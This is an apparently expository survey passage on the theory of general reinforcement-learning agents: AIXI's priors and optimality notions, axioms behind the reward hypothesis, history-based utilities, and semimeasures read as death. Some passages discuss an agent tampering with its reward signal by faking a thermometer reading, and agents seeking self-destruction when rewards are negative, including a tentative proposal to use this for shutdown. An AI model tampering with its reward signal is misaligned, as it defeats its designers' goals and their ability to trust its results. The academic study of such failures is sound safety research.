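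The central assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the class of hypotheses from which AIQI learns includes the true distribution of its own returns. That distribution depends on the agent's behaviour, which depends on its predictions, so the requirement is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy it using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves call it.

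Under this assumption, Bayesian learning makes the predicted returns accurate on the histories the agent produces. Since every action always has some probability, the predictions also become accurate for every short sequence of actions the agent might take next. The agent then nearly always picks the action with the highest value, given how it will behave later. Its total gap is at most the discounted sum of these one-step losses over L steps, plus γ^L for all later steps, and the settings make both parts small.

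The guarantee is surprising given earlier work. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that exploration has to be much more complicated in general environments than in bandits, and identifies environments that change over time as a key challenge for agents that only occasionally act at random. Kim and Lee avoid much of this complication by never reducing τ and accepting a gap above 0. If τ fell to 0, the agent could reach a smaller gap, but it might stop testing long sequences of actions too early.

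An agent with a fixed τ can meet the guarantee and still do badly in the long run. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the other leads to rewards of 0 forever. With τ = 0.001, the agent picks the fatal action by chance with probability 0.0005 at each step, even after learning what it does. It enters the trap after 2,000 steps on average, so its long-run average reward is 0. But if γ is 0.9, its normalised value is about 0.995 before then, and the gap from the optimal value is never more than about 0.005. The gap is small because discounting gives almost no weight to losses beyond the effective horizon, even certain ones.

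### Optimality relative to a prior

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected return, measured from the first step, in a mixture of environments weighted by their prior probabilities. AIXI is an example. Unlike asymptotic optimality, Bayes-optimality penalises an agent for entering a trap that it had reason to expect.

The weakness of Bayes-optimality is that the agent may never correct a mistaken prior. AIXI's predictions about the results of its own policy become accurate, but it may learn nothing about actions it never takes. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI stops exploring in some environments. Bayes-optimal policies are strongly asymptotically optimal in the more restricted class of ergodic MDPs with an effective horizon that grows without bound.

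Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly the prior can mislead AIXI. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic prior". This prior gives high probability to an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates from π.

A numerical example illustrates the proof. The punishing environment has weight 0.5 and the usual mixture has weight 0.05 (weights may add up to less than 1). As long as the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their ratio. After updating, their probabilities are about 0.91 and 0.09. Departing from π is worth nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the usual mixture, so its overall value is at most about 0.09. If the usual mixture gives π a value above 0.1, following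 π is the only optimal action. AIXI will therefore follow π until the expected value of doing so becomes very low, whatever the true environment is.

The theorem holds for any discount sequence with a finite sum and for the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It affects even simple tasks. If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and the others wrongly, AIXI with the corresponding prior does the same, and so does worse than an agent that guesses at random. In a bandit problem, AIXI can stay on any machine with a positive expected payout. But if AIXI counts only the next reward, as in Majeed's framework with γ = 0, it succeeds at sequence prediction, because the threat of later punishment cannot influence it.

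For an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter construct an indifference prior in which m random bits scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all settings of these bits, the percepts do not depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal in the mixture.

Extra exploration can correct a dogmatic prior. BayesExp, an agent from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, adds periods of exploration to a Bayes-optimal policy and achieves weak asymptotic optimality for any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This dilemma has no general solution, because an agent with a dogmatic prior, which should test the trap it imagines, may have seen exactly the same evidence as an agent with a good prior, which should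 avoid a real trap.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on the prior. In the version that Leike and Hutter study, an agent's score is its expected normalised return at the start, averaged over all environments in the class. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but under another prior its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For example, suppose the measure gives 99% of its weight to an environment where rewards are always 0 after AIXI's first action and always 1 after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some prior.

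Pareto optimality avoids weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it in any class that contains all computable environments. If a second policy seems to improve on a first, the two must choose different actions after some history. One can then construct an environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives reward 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The second policy does worse there, so it is not an improvement. This environment is computable even if neither policy is, because its program stores only one finite history and one action. The proof works for every discount sequence with a finite sum.

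Bayes-optimality is hard to rescue by requiring a natural prior. AIXI's prior depends on program lengths, which depend on the programming language, and the dogmatic and indifference priors both come from artificial languages. One could try to exclude such languages by requiring that programs be easy to translate between the chosen language and a reference language, but some dogmatic priors would still pass. With a threshold of 0.1, translating a program from the reference language into the dogmatic one adds only 4 bits. Translating in the other direction adds roughly the length of a description of the reference language, the policy and the threshold, which is short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. The test also requires choosing a reference language, which again raises the question of which language is natural.

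## Preferences and utility functions that discounted reward can express

The results so far take the rewards as given. One can also start from a designer's preferences and ask whether any rewards express them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents that use their whole history, in environments that need not be Markov.

### From preferences to a utility

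The designer compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. For example, a designer may have to say whether a robot that always delivers the coffee late is better than one that delivers it on time with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the cup. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms under which numbers can represent such preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
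- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on histories such that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary. If the best history has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, any other history has utility p when the designer finds it exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise.

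A utility function u can be converted directly into a reward. When a transition t, consisting of an observation and an action, extends the history h, the reward is u(ht) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward hypothesis is then trivially true, but that the agent may need a complete memory to compute its reward. General reinforcement learning allows rewards that depend on the complete history. But the sum is undiscounted, so this construction does not justify a γ below 1.

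One way to compare policies when interaction never ends is to call one at least as good as another if, from some n onwards, its n-step history distribution is at least as good. This can leave policies unranked even when preferences over finite histories are complete. Suppose one policy earns rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 repeatedly, another earns 0, 1, 1, 0 repeatedly, and utility is the plain sum of rewards. The first policy is ahead after one step, behind after three and ahead again after five. The lead keeps changing, so the two policies are unranked. With a constant γ between 0 and 1, the first policy is better, because each cycle gives it an advantage proportional to (1−γ)(1−γ²), which is positive.

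### Rewards that need no memory

A fifth axiom makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest transition alone. Let tA be the lottery A with the transition t placed before every history in it. The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition, such that for all lotteries A and B the designer is indifferent between two mixtures:

- tA with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B
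- tB with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A

Writing out the expected utilities and rearranging them gives

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Placing t before any two histories therefore multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). If γ(t) = 0.5 and A is better than B by 10, then tA is better than tB by 5. If γ(t) = 1, the designer does not mind which of two equally likely histories has t placed before it.

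Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), and applying it repeatedly gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. They also give an algorithm that finds the rewards and discount factors by comparing single transitions and transitions taken twice in a row. For example, if a transition t has utility 2 when taken once and 3 when taken twice in a row, then 3 = 2 + 2γ(t), so γ(t) = 0.5.

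An example from earlier work by David Abel and others shows what the fifth axiom excludes. A designer wants an agent to choose different actions in two successive states. If the agent chooses "left" in the first state, "right" is better in the second, and if it chooses "right" first, "left" is better. The first transition can therefore reverse a preference, which no discount factor between 0 and 1 can do. A reward that depends on history can express this goal by giving 1 if the second action differs from the first. For general reinforcement learning, the failure therefore comes from the reward's lack of memory rather than from the goal itself.

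### Discount factors that depend on state and action

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula by comparing prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that earlier history does not affect these preferences, and shows that one can ensure this by splitting states whenever it does. To a version of the four axioms above, he adds three more:

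1. If two policies produce the same behaviour from a state, they are equally good there.
2. The agent ranks plans for later steps in the same way just before and just after taking an action.
3. If the agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

The second condition leads to discounting. The utilities before and after the action rank the same lotteries over plans in the same way, so they can differ only in their zero point and unit. Therefore

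U(s, a, then Π) = R(s,a) + γ(s,a) × expected U(s′, Π)

where Π is the later plan, s′ is the next state, R(s,a) accounts for the shift in the zero point and γ(s,a) for the change of unit.

Here γ(s,a) may exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the third condition holds. Earlier derivations in economics required the factor to be at most 1, because otherwise repeating one step many times before a fixed outcome would make the utility grow without bound. Pitis objects that such repetition may be impossible, just as a chess game cannot consist of the same opening move played forever. Bowling and colleagues, by contrast, allow all finite sequences of transitions and include the limit of 1 in their axiom.

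Pitis gives an example of preferences that discounted reward with a constant γ cannot express. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that descend. If γ is 0.9, rewards chosen to match the utilities of the best policy and of one-step departures from it make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Every other γ below 1 fails too.

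A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the best plan from either upper path is worth 80, and that postponing the descent by one step lowers this to 70. With a constant γ, never descending lowers the value by 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1−γ) on both paths. The designer's utilities require a loss of 30 on the high path and 80 on the middle one. The first loss requires γ = 2/3 and the second γ = 7/8, so no constant γ gives both.

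### What this implies for a constant γ

Neither set of axioms implies a constant γ. To obtain one, a designer must also require that every transition shrink later differences by the same factor. This is reasonable if all steps take equally long and delay is the only reason for discounting, but less so if one step takes a second and another an hour.

However, when rewards may depend on history, a constant γ can often replace a varying one. The new i-th reward is the i-th reward in Bowling and colleagues' formula multiplied by γ(t₁) × … × γ(tᵢ₋₁) and divided by γ^(i−1). Constant discounting multiplies this reward by γ^(i−1), which cancels the division. If no transition has a factor above γ, the new reward is never larger in magnitude than the old one.

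In the simplified cliff example, staying on the high path has a reward of 70 − (2/3) × 80 ≈ 16.7 with that path's discount factor of 2/3. With a constant γ of 0.9, the designer can give a reward of 16.7 for the first step on the path and multiply the reward by (2/3)/0.9 ≈ 0.74 at each further step. The return is again 50. The cliff is therefore a counterexample to using a constant γ with a fixed reward for each state and action, but not to Majeed's framework.

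Even with fixed rewards, a constant γ can represent the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, the rewards

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ × expected U*(s′)

give an MDP with the same optimal policy and the same optimal values, where U* is the utility of acting optimally. With γ = 0, the reward is simply the optimal action value. But a designer who can compute these rewards has already solved the problem, and the MDP may rank the remaining policies wrongly, as it does on the cliff. Pitis considers this potentially serious because a real agent may never find the optimal policy.

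### Doubts about the axioms

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that shape the field. They argue that writing down a Markov reward function commits a designer to all five axioms, which some goals may not satisfy, but they do not reject the hypothesis outright.

Completeness is questionable because some values may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Incomparability differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should choose the breakfast once it gets slightly better, while someone who cannot compare them may still have no preference. A reward function must set an exact exchange rate between the walk and the breakfast.

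Critics question the independence axiom because of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10%, $1 million with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence implies that the preference should not change. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing goals from the behaviour that pursues them. This is a good answer if people regard their choices as mistakes, but not if they stand by them after reflection.

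Goals with constraints give a stronger case against independence, because designers often adopt them deliberately. In a simplified version of an example from Bowling and colleagues, a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its expected safety margin at 0 or above.

| Route | Reward for speed | Safety margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast | 1 | −1 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 |

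The medium route is better than the fast one because the fast one breaks the constraint. If each is mixed equally with the careful route, the fast mixture has a speed reward of 0.5 and a margin of 0, while the medium mixture has a speed reward of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the fast mixture is better, which reverses the preference.

The best policy for this robot is to toss a fair coin to choose between the fast route and the careful one. No reward function can make this the only optimal policy. The coin toss has an expected return equal to the average of the two routes' expected returns, so if it is optimal, always taking the fast route must be optimal too.

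Aversion to risk can make an agent's best choice depend on rewards it has already received. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it picks the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. This requires remembering the first reward, and they propose adding that information to the state. This solves the memory problem, but a penalty on variance also violates independence. A designer who maximises the mean minus twice the variance prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0.9. But an equal chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while an equal chance of 0.9 or 0 scores 0.45 − 0.405 = 0.045, so the preference reverses. History-based rewards therefore cannot express this designer's whole ranking.

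In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept the theorem on its own terms but extend these doubts to living things. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces species in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that cannot be ranked on a single scale. This argument does not show that a grasshopper's own goals violate completeness. They also describe survival as a criterion to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise, but such a criterion still ranks all histories, placing those in which the organism survives above the rest.

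Their argument about independence concerns bodily needs, such as a stable temperature, which they compare to constrained goals. The comparison works if the limit applies to an expectation or a probability, such as a maximum risk of starvation. But a lethal temperature is a limit on each history, and assigning a utility of 0 to every history that crosses it satisfies independence.

### Utility functions on whole histories

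A designer who accepts the first four axioms but not the fifth can have the agent maximise the utility of its whole history directly, though researchers have proposed such agents mainly because an agent maximising a reward signal may tamper with the signal.

Suppose the goal is a warm room, and the agent can either turn on the heating or hold a match under the thermometer. A reward based on the thermometer reading would be the same in both cases. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard instead defines utility in terms of a model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions. If the model represents the room's temperature separately from the reading, the utility can depend on the temperature. Hibbard acknowledges that the designer's specification may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

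His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines this utility as u(h, z), where h is the interaction history and z is a history of the model's internal states. The model is a stochastic program, so several internal histories may be consistent with the same h. Averaging over them gives a utility function of h alone, which depends on all of h because the agent infers its model from all of h.

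In the forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen (2012) objects that a utility function over actions and observations still covers only what the agent can see. He makes utility depend on the agent's actions and on the program that generates the environment. Utility can then differ between a program that contains a warm room and one that contains a cold room with a faked temperature reading, even though both produce the same observations. The agent weights programs as AIXI does and maximises the weighted sum of their utilities.

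Mennen says that this removes the danger of tampering, but it does so only if the utility function can be defined in terms of what matters inside an arbitrary program. The designer would have to specify what counts as a room and as its temperature in every possible program, which may be harder than protecting a thermometer.

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, from a 2014 paper, need no goal in the outside world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes them as exploring out of an intrinsic desire for surprise. In the version named after Claude Shannon, the utility of a history is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the percepts in it. With logarithms to base 2, a percept of probability 1/2 adds 1, one of probability 1/1,024 adds 10, and one of probability 1 adds nothing. The "square" version uses minus the probability itself.

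The Shannon utility is a sum of history-based rewards, one for each percept. It can grow without limit, so the agent needs a finite lifetime or discounting. It also has a weakness in random environments, because watching a fair coin adds 1 to the utility at every toss even after the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin.

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to any continuous utility function on histories, with or without rewards, and include histories that end. The agent keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. They say their framework covers the earlier proposals. This is straightforward for agents with a finite lifetime, because a utility that depends only on the first T steps is always continuous.

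### Why continuity guarantees an optimal policy

After the first t steps of an endless history, let m_t and M_t be the least and greatest utilities still possible over all endless continuations. The continuity condition requires M_t − m_t, the part of the utility that remains undecided, to shrink to 0 along every endless history. The undiscounted wait-or-take environment violates this condition.

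If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the difference must shrink at a common rate. For every ε there is a number of steps T after which less than ε remains undecided, whatever the history. If some ε had no such T, there would be histories of every length with at least ε undecided. All their beginnings would also have at least ε undecided, because the undecided part never grows. Only finitely many first steps are possible, so infinitely many of these histories would share one. Infinitely many of those would share a second step, and so on. The shared steps would form an infinite history along which at least ε always remained undecided, contradicting continuity.

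There is a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the least upper bound. They can all be deterministic, because a random policy is an average of deterministic ones. Infinitely many of them choose the same action at the first history. We keep those, discard the others, and repeat the selection at each later history in turn. The selected actions define a policy. For every T, policies arbitrarily far along the original sequence agree with this policy for the first T steps.

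Two policies that agree for T steps produce the same histories with the same probabilities over those steps, so their expected utilities differ by at most ε. The selected policy is therefore within ε of the least upper bound for every ε, so it attains that bound. Wyeth and Hutter combine finite choices and continuity in this way to obtain their optimal policy.

Mennen proves a similar result under a different condition. For each environment program, the utility must converge whenever the sequences of actions converge. A finite set of programs carries all but a small fraction of the total weight, and the utilities under those programs converge together. The remaining programs matter little because utility is bounded. The condition does not restrict how utility changes from one program to another, so it also allows some utilities that are not continuous functions of the history. For designers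 who reject the condition, Mennen suggests choosing a policy within ε of the least upper bound at the start and following it forever.

### Converting a utility into discounted rewards

Any discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because the rewards still to come can change the sum by at most the remaining discount weight times the range of rewards. The following derivation, which does not come from the cited works, shows which utilities can be written as a discounted sum with a constant γ between 0 and 1.

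Let the t-th reward after the start be

r_t = γ^(−(t−1)) × (m_t − m_(t−1))

It depends only on the history up to step t. It is never negative, since the least possible utility can only rise as the history rules out continuations. In the return, r_t has weight γ^(t−1), which cancels the first factor:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) + …

The discounted rewards up to step t sum to m_t − m₀. If u is continuous, m_t converges to u, so the return is u − m₀. Because m₀ is the same for all histories, subtracting it does not change their ranking. The return from a later step t is γ^(−t)(u − m_t), which also ranks the remaining options as u does.

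For example, let u be 1 if the agent's first two actions differ and 0 otherwise. The least possible utility is 0 until the second action and rises to 1 if that action differs from the first. With γ = 0.9, the reward for choosing a different second action is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, which is worth 1 after discounting.

Majeed's framework also requires bounded rewards. Suppose at most Cγ^t of the utility remains undecided after t steps, for some constant C. A single step can raise the least possible utility by at most the amount that was undecided before it, so m_t − m_(t−1) is at most Cγ^(t−1), and r_t is at most C. Dividing all rewards by C puts them between 0 and 1.

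Conversely, suppose u is a constant plus a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and B. After t steps, the later rewards can add at most

Bγ^t + Bγ^(t+1) + … = Bγ^t/(1−γ)

The undecided part must therefore shrink at least as fast as a constant times γ^t. This condition is necessary and sufficient, however one constructs the rewards.

Some continuous utilities fail the condition for every γ. Suppose pressing a button for the first time at step t has utility 1/t, and never pressing it has utility 0. After t steps without a press, the utility can still vary by up to 1/(t+1), which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of γ^t. But other discount sequences can express this utility. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), a reward of 1 at every step from the first press onwards gives a return of 1/t.

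Every continuous utility u is a discounted sum of bounded rewards for some discount sequence. To construct the rewards, we subtract m₀ from u so that its least value is 0. We then choose positive weights whose remaining sum tends to 0 but is never less than the largest gap that can remain between the greatest and least possible utilities. At each step, we add the smallest non-negative weighted reward that keeps the total so far plus the remaining weights at least as large as the greatest utility still possible. This weighted reward never exceeds the step's weight, so the reward itself is at most 1. The total converges to u and never exceeds the least utility still possible.

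### Pressing a button at least once

A simple goal lies outside all of these classes. Let u be 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Until the agent presses it, both outcomes remain possible, so the undecided part stays at 1 however long the agent waits. No γ below 1 and no other discount sequence with a finite sum can express this utility with bounded rewards. The formula for r_t gives a reward of γ^(−(t−1)) for a first press at step t, so that the return is the same whenever the first press happens. With γ = 0.9, this reward is about 2.9 at step 11 and about 37,600 at step 101.

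| Utility | Most that can be undecided after t steps | Discounting that can express it with bounded rewards |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 if the agent presses by step T | 1 before step T, then 0 | Any constant γ above 0 |
| 0.9^(t−1) for a first press at step t | 0.9^t | Any constant γ from 0.9 up to 1 |
| 1/t for a first press at step t | 1/(t+1) | No constant γ, but other sequences |
| 1 for a press at any step | 1 | None |

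Discounted reward can easily express a preference for pressing early. A reward of 1 for the first press, with γ = 0.9, gives the second utility in the table. It can also express indifference to when the first press happens, up to a deadline T. If a first press at step t earns γ^(T−t) when t ≤ T and nothing otherwise, every first press by the deadline has the same return, γ^(T−1). But with γ = 0.99 and T = 459, this return is about 0.01, so a policy that never presses is within about 0.01 of the optimum.

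Suppose a designer wants the agent to press a button at some point and does not care when. Without a deadline, discounted reward cannot express this preference, because the return from pressing would have to exceed the return from never pressing by the same amount, however late the first press. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, first pressing at step 50 and never pressing can differ in return by at most 0.9⁴⁹ × 10, or about 0.06, and this limit shrinks to 0 as the first press moves later.

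The axioms of Bowling and colleagues allow the goal of pressing at least once, no matter when. If waiting has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1, and pressing has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0, then any history with a press has utility 1, and the reward depends only on the latest transition. The agent can reach this maximum by pressing immediately. But before the first press, waiting and pressing always have the same optimal action value of 1, so an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never presses and gets 0.

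## Environments that may end: reward shifts and computability

The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, and in Majeed's framework the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary too. Majeed assumes that interaction never stops, so converting bounded rewards to the range from 0 to 1 does not change the agent's decisions. Dividing all rewards by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies, as normalising the return does. Subtracting the lowest reward preserves it as well, because adding a constant c to every reward gives

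(Rₙ₊₁ + c) + γ(Rₙ₊₂ + c) + γ²(Rₙ₊₃ + c) + … = Gₙ + c/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises every policy's value by 10 at every history. The optimal value also rises by 10, so the gap between a policy's value and the optimal value stays the same.

Suppose a constant c is added to every reward. If the interaction can end, the agent receives c only at the steps it reaches, so the addition changes a policy's value by cW, where W is the expected total discount weight of those steps. If a game stops with probability 1/10 after each step whatever the agent does, W is the same for all policies and adding c doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change only if the agent's actions affect how long the interaction lasts.

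### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each step the agent can choose a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky one. The risky action ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before any reward arrives, and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights add up to 1.

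An agent that always plays safe has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk receives the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), so its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the safe action give 0 and the risky one give 1. The values become 0 and 1/3, and the preference reverses. Majeed's conversion makes this change because the lowest reward is 1 and the highest is 2. The optimal policy therefore changes from always playing safe to always taking the risk.

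The safe policy loses more because it collects more rewards. Its W is 1, while that of the risky policy is 1/3, so the subtraction lowers the safe policy's value three times as much. Subtracting 1/2 would give both policies a value of 1/2.

The Bellman equation still holds in this environment, but after the risky action the probabilities of the next percepts add up to only 1/2. The missing probability of 1/2 contributes nothing to the sum, which amounts to giving the ending a value of 0. This value stays at 0 when the designer shifts all the rewards, so lowering them makes the ending more attractive compared with continuing.

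### Why AIXI has to consider endings

A function that assigns probabilities to histories in this way is a semimeasure. After any history h and action a, a semimeasure ν satisfies

sum over e of ν(e | ha) ≤ 1

and the shortfall, 1 minus the sum, is the semimeasure loss. In the perilous environment, the loss is 0 after the safe action and 1/2 after the risky one.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. This distribution assigns each finite history the probability that interaction stops at the end of that history. For the policy that always takes the risk, interaction stops after k rewards with probability 2^(−(k+1)). These probabilities add up to 1, so the interaction is certain to end.

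AIXI's class of environments contains semimeasures because programs specify the environments, and a program may stop producing percepts. For example, a program might print one percept and then search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, printing a second percept only if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists. We can still approximate the probability of the second percept from below, starting at 0 and raising the estimate to 1 if the program ever prints that percept. Functions that a program can approximate from below are called lower semicomputable.

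A designer might want to remove all programs that eventually stop producing output, but no algorithm can identify them all. AIXI's mixture therefore includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure and has some semimeasure loss itself, even if the agent's actual environment never ends.

### Death and the reward range

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies. A policy chooses an action after each percept, so an agent that receives no more percepts cannot act again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* similarly interprets the loss as a chance that the agent's world ends.

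Martin and colleagues consider a second way to model death. They add a "death percept" with reward 0 and give it the missing probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Once this percept appears, the environment repeats it forever. They prove that every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one, because the added histories contribute only rewards of 0. An agent that models its environment with a semimeasure therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 forever, although the model contains no such reward.

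An explicit death percept also makes it possible to shift rewards safely. In the perilous environment, subtracting 1 from every reward then also lowers the reward for being dead to −1. The risky policy spends an expected weight of 2/3 dead, so its value becomes 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The safe policy has value 0, so it remains the better choice.

Without this adjustment, the range of the rewards determines whether the agent seeks death. Martin and colleagues study an agent that knows its environment and always has some action whose value is not 0. If rewards are non-negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

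For example, suppose an agent can stay in a room that gives a reward of 0.3 at every step or jump off a cliff and die. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 3 and jumping is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying is worth −7, while jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

An agent with non-negative rewards may still risk death, because the result applies only when death is certain. In the perilous environment with rewards of 0 and 1, an agent following the best policy has a 1/2 chance of dying at every step, so it survives ten steps with probability 1/1,024.

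Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, and the designer would not have to specify a condition that triggers the shutdown. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. The mechanism also depends on how the agent models shutdown. If the agent expects to keep receiving blank percepts with a reward of −1 after shutdown, it would not expect shutting down to end its negative rewards.

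### What survival teaches an agent

An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate the probability of death, but it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues compare the agent's belief in a risky environment with its belief in a safe counterpart, which rescales the percept probabilities to add up to 1. Each step the agent survives despite a risk of death shifts its belief towards the safe counterpart.

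Suppose that the agent initially considers the two environments equally likely, and that each step in the risky one is fatal with probability 0.1. After the agent survives 20 steps, the ratio of its belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe one is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Its probability for the risky environment has fallen from 50% to about 11%, and its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%. If the environment is the risky one, that chance is still 10%.

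This uses the evidence correctly. If 1,000 agents start in each environment, about 1,122 are alive after 20 steps, and only about 122 of them face any risk. The survivors' estimate is right for the whole group but too low for those 122.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death, on the path it follows, tends to 0 in any computable environment, safe or risky. This limit has little relevance to environments with a constant risk of death, since an agent that faces a risk of 0.1 at every step has probability 0 of surviving forever.

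AIXI may remain convinced that actions it doesn't take would kill it. If it never jumps off a cliff, for example, it never gets the evidence of surviving the jump, so its belief that the jump is deadly does not weaken. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that no action could kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. For example, if the program that searches for an even number stops producing output, it may just be a poor predictor, and the agent may be in no danger. Conversely, a program could describe a robot's destruction without any loss by printing blank percepts forever afterwards.

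One proposal is to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what happens next. A semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, called a credal set. Each distribution assigns every event at least the probability that the semimeasure assigns it, and the distributions differ in how they divide the missing probability among the possible continuations.

Suppose the next reward is 1 with probability 0.5 and is 0.4 with probability 0.3, and the remaining probability of 0.2 is missing. If these are the only possible rewards, the expected reward lies between 0.7, when all the missing probability goes to 0.4, and 0.82, when it all goes to 1.

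To get a single number from the semimeasure, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a non-negative return G, it is

integral from b = 0 to ∞ of ν(G ≥ b) db

For an ordinary distribution, this area equals the expectation. For a semimeasure, the probability of stopping after a history counts towards the event G ≥ b only if every continuation of that history would give a return of at least b. In the example, the reward is at least b with probability 1 for b up to 0.4, and with probability 0.5 for larger b up to 1. The area is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This is the lowest expectation in the credal set, and a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler implies that the Choquet integral equals the lowest expectation for all the semimeasures considered here.

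If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst case assigns the missing probability to a reward of 0, and the value falls to 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62. The death reading gives the same number. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal whenever the set of possible rewards is finite, contains no negative numbers and includes 0. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the return, just as if the environment had ended.

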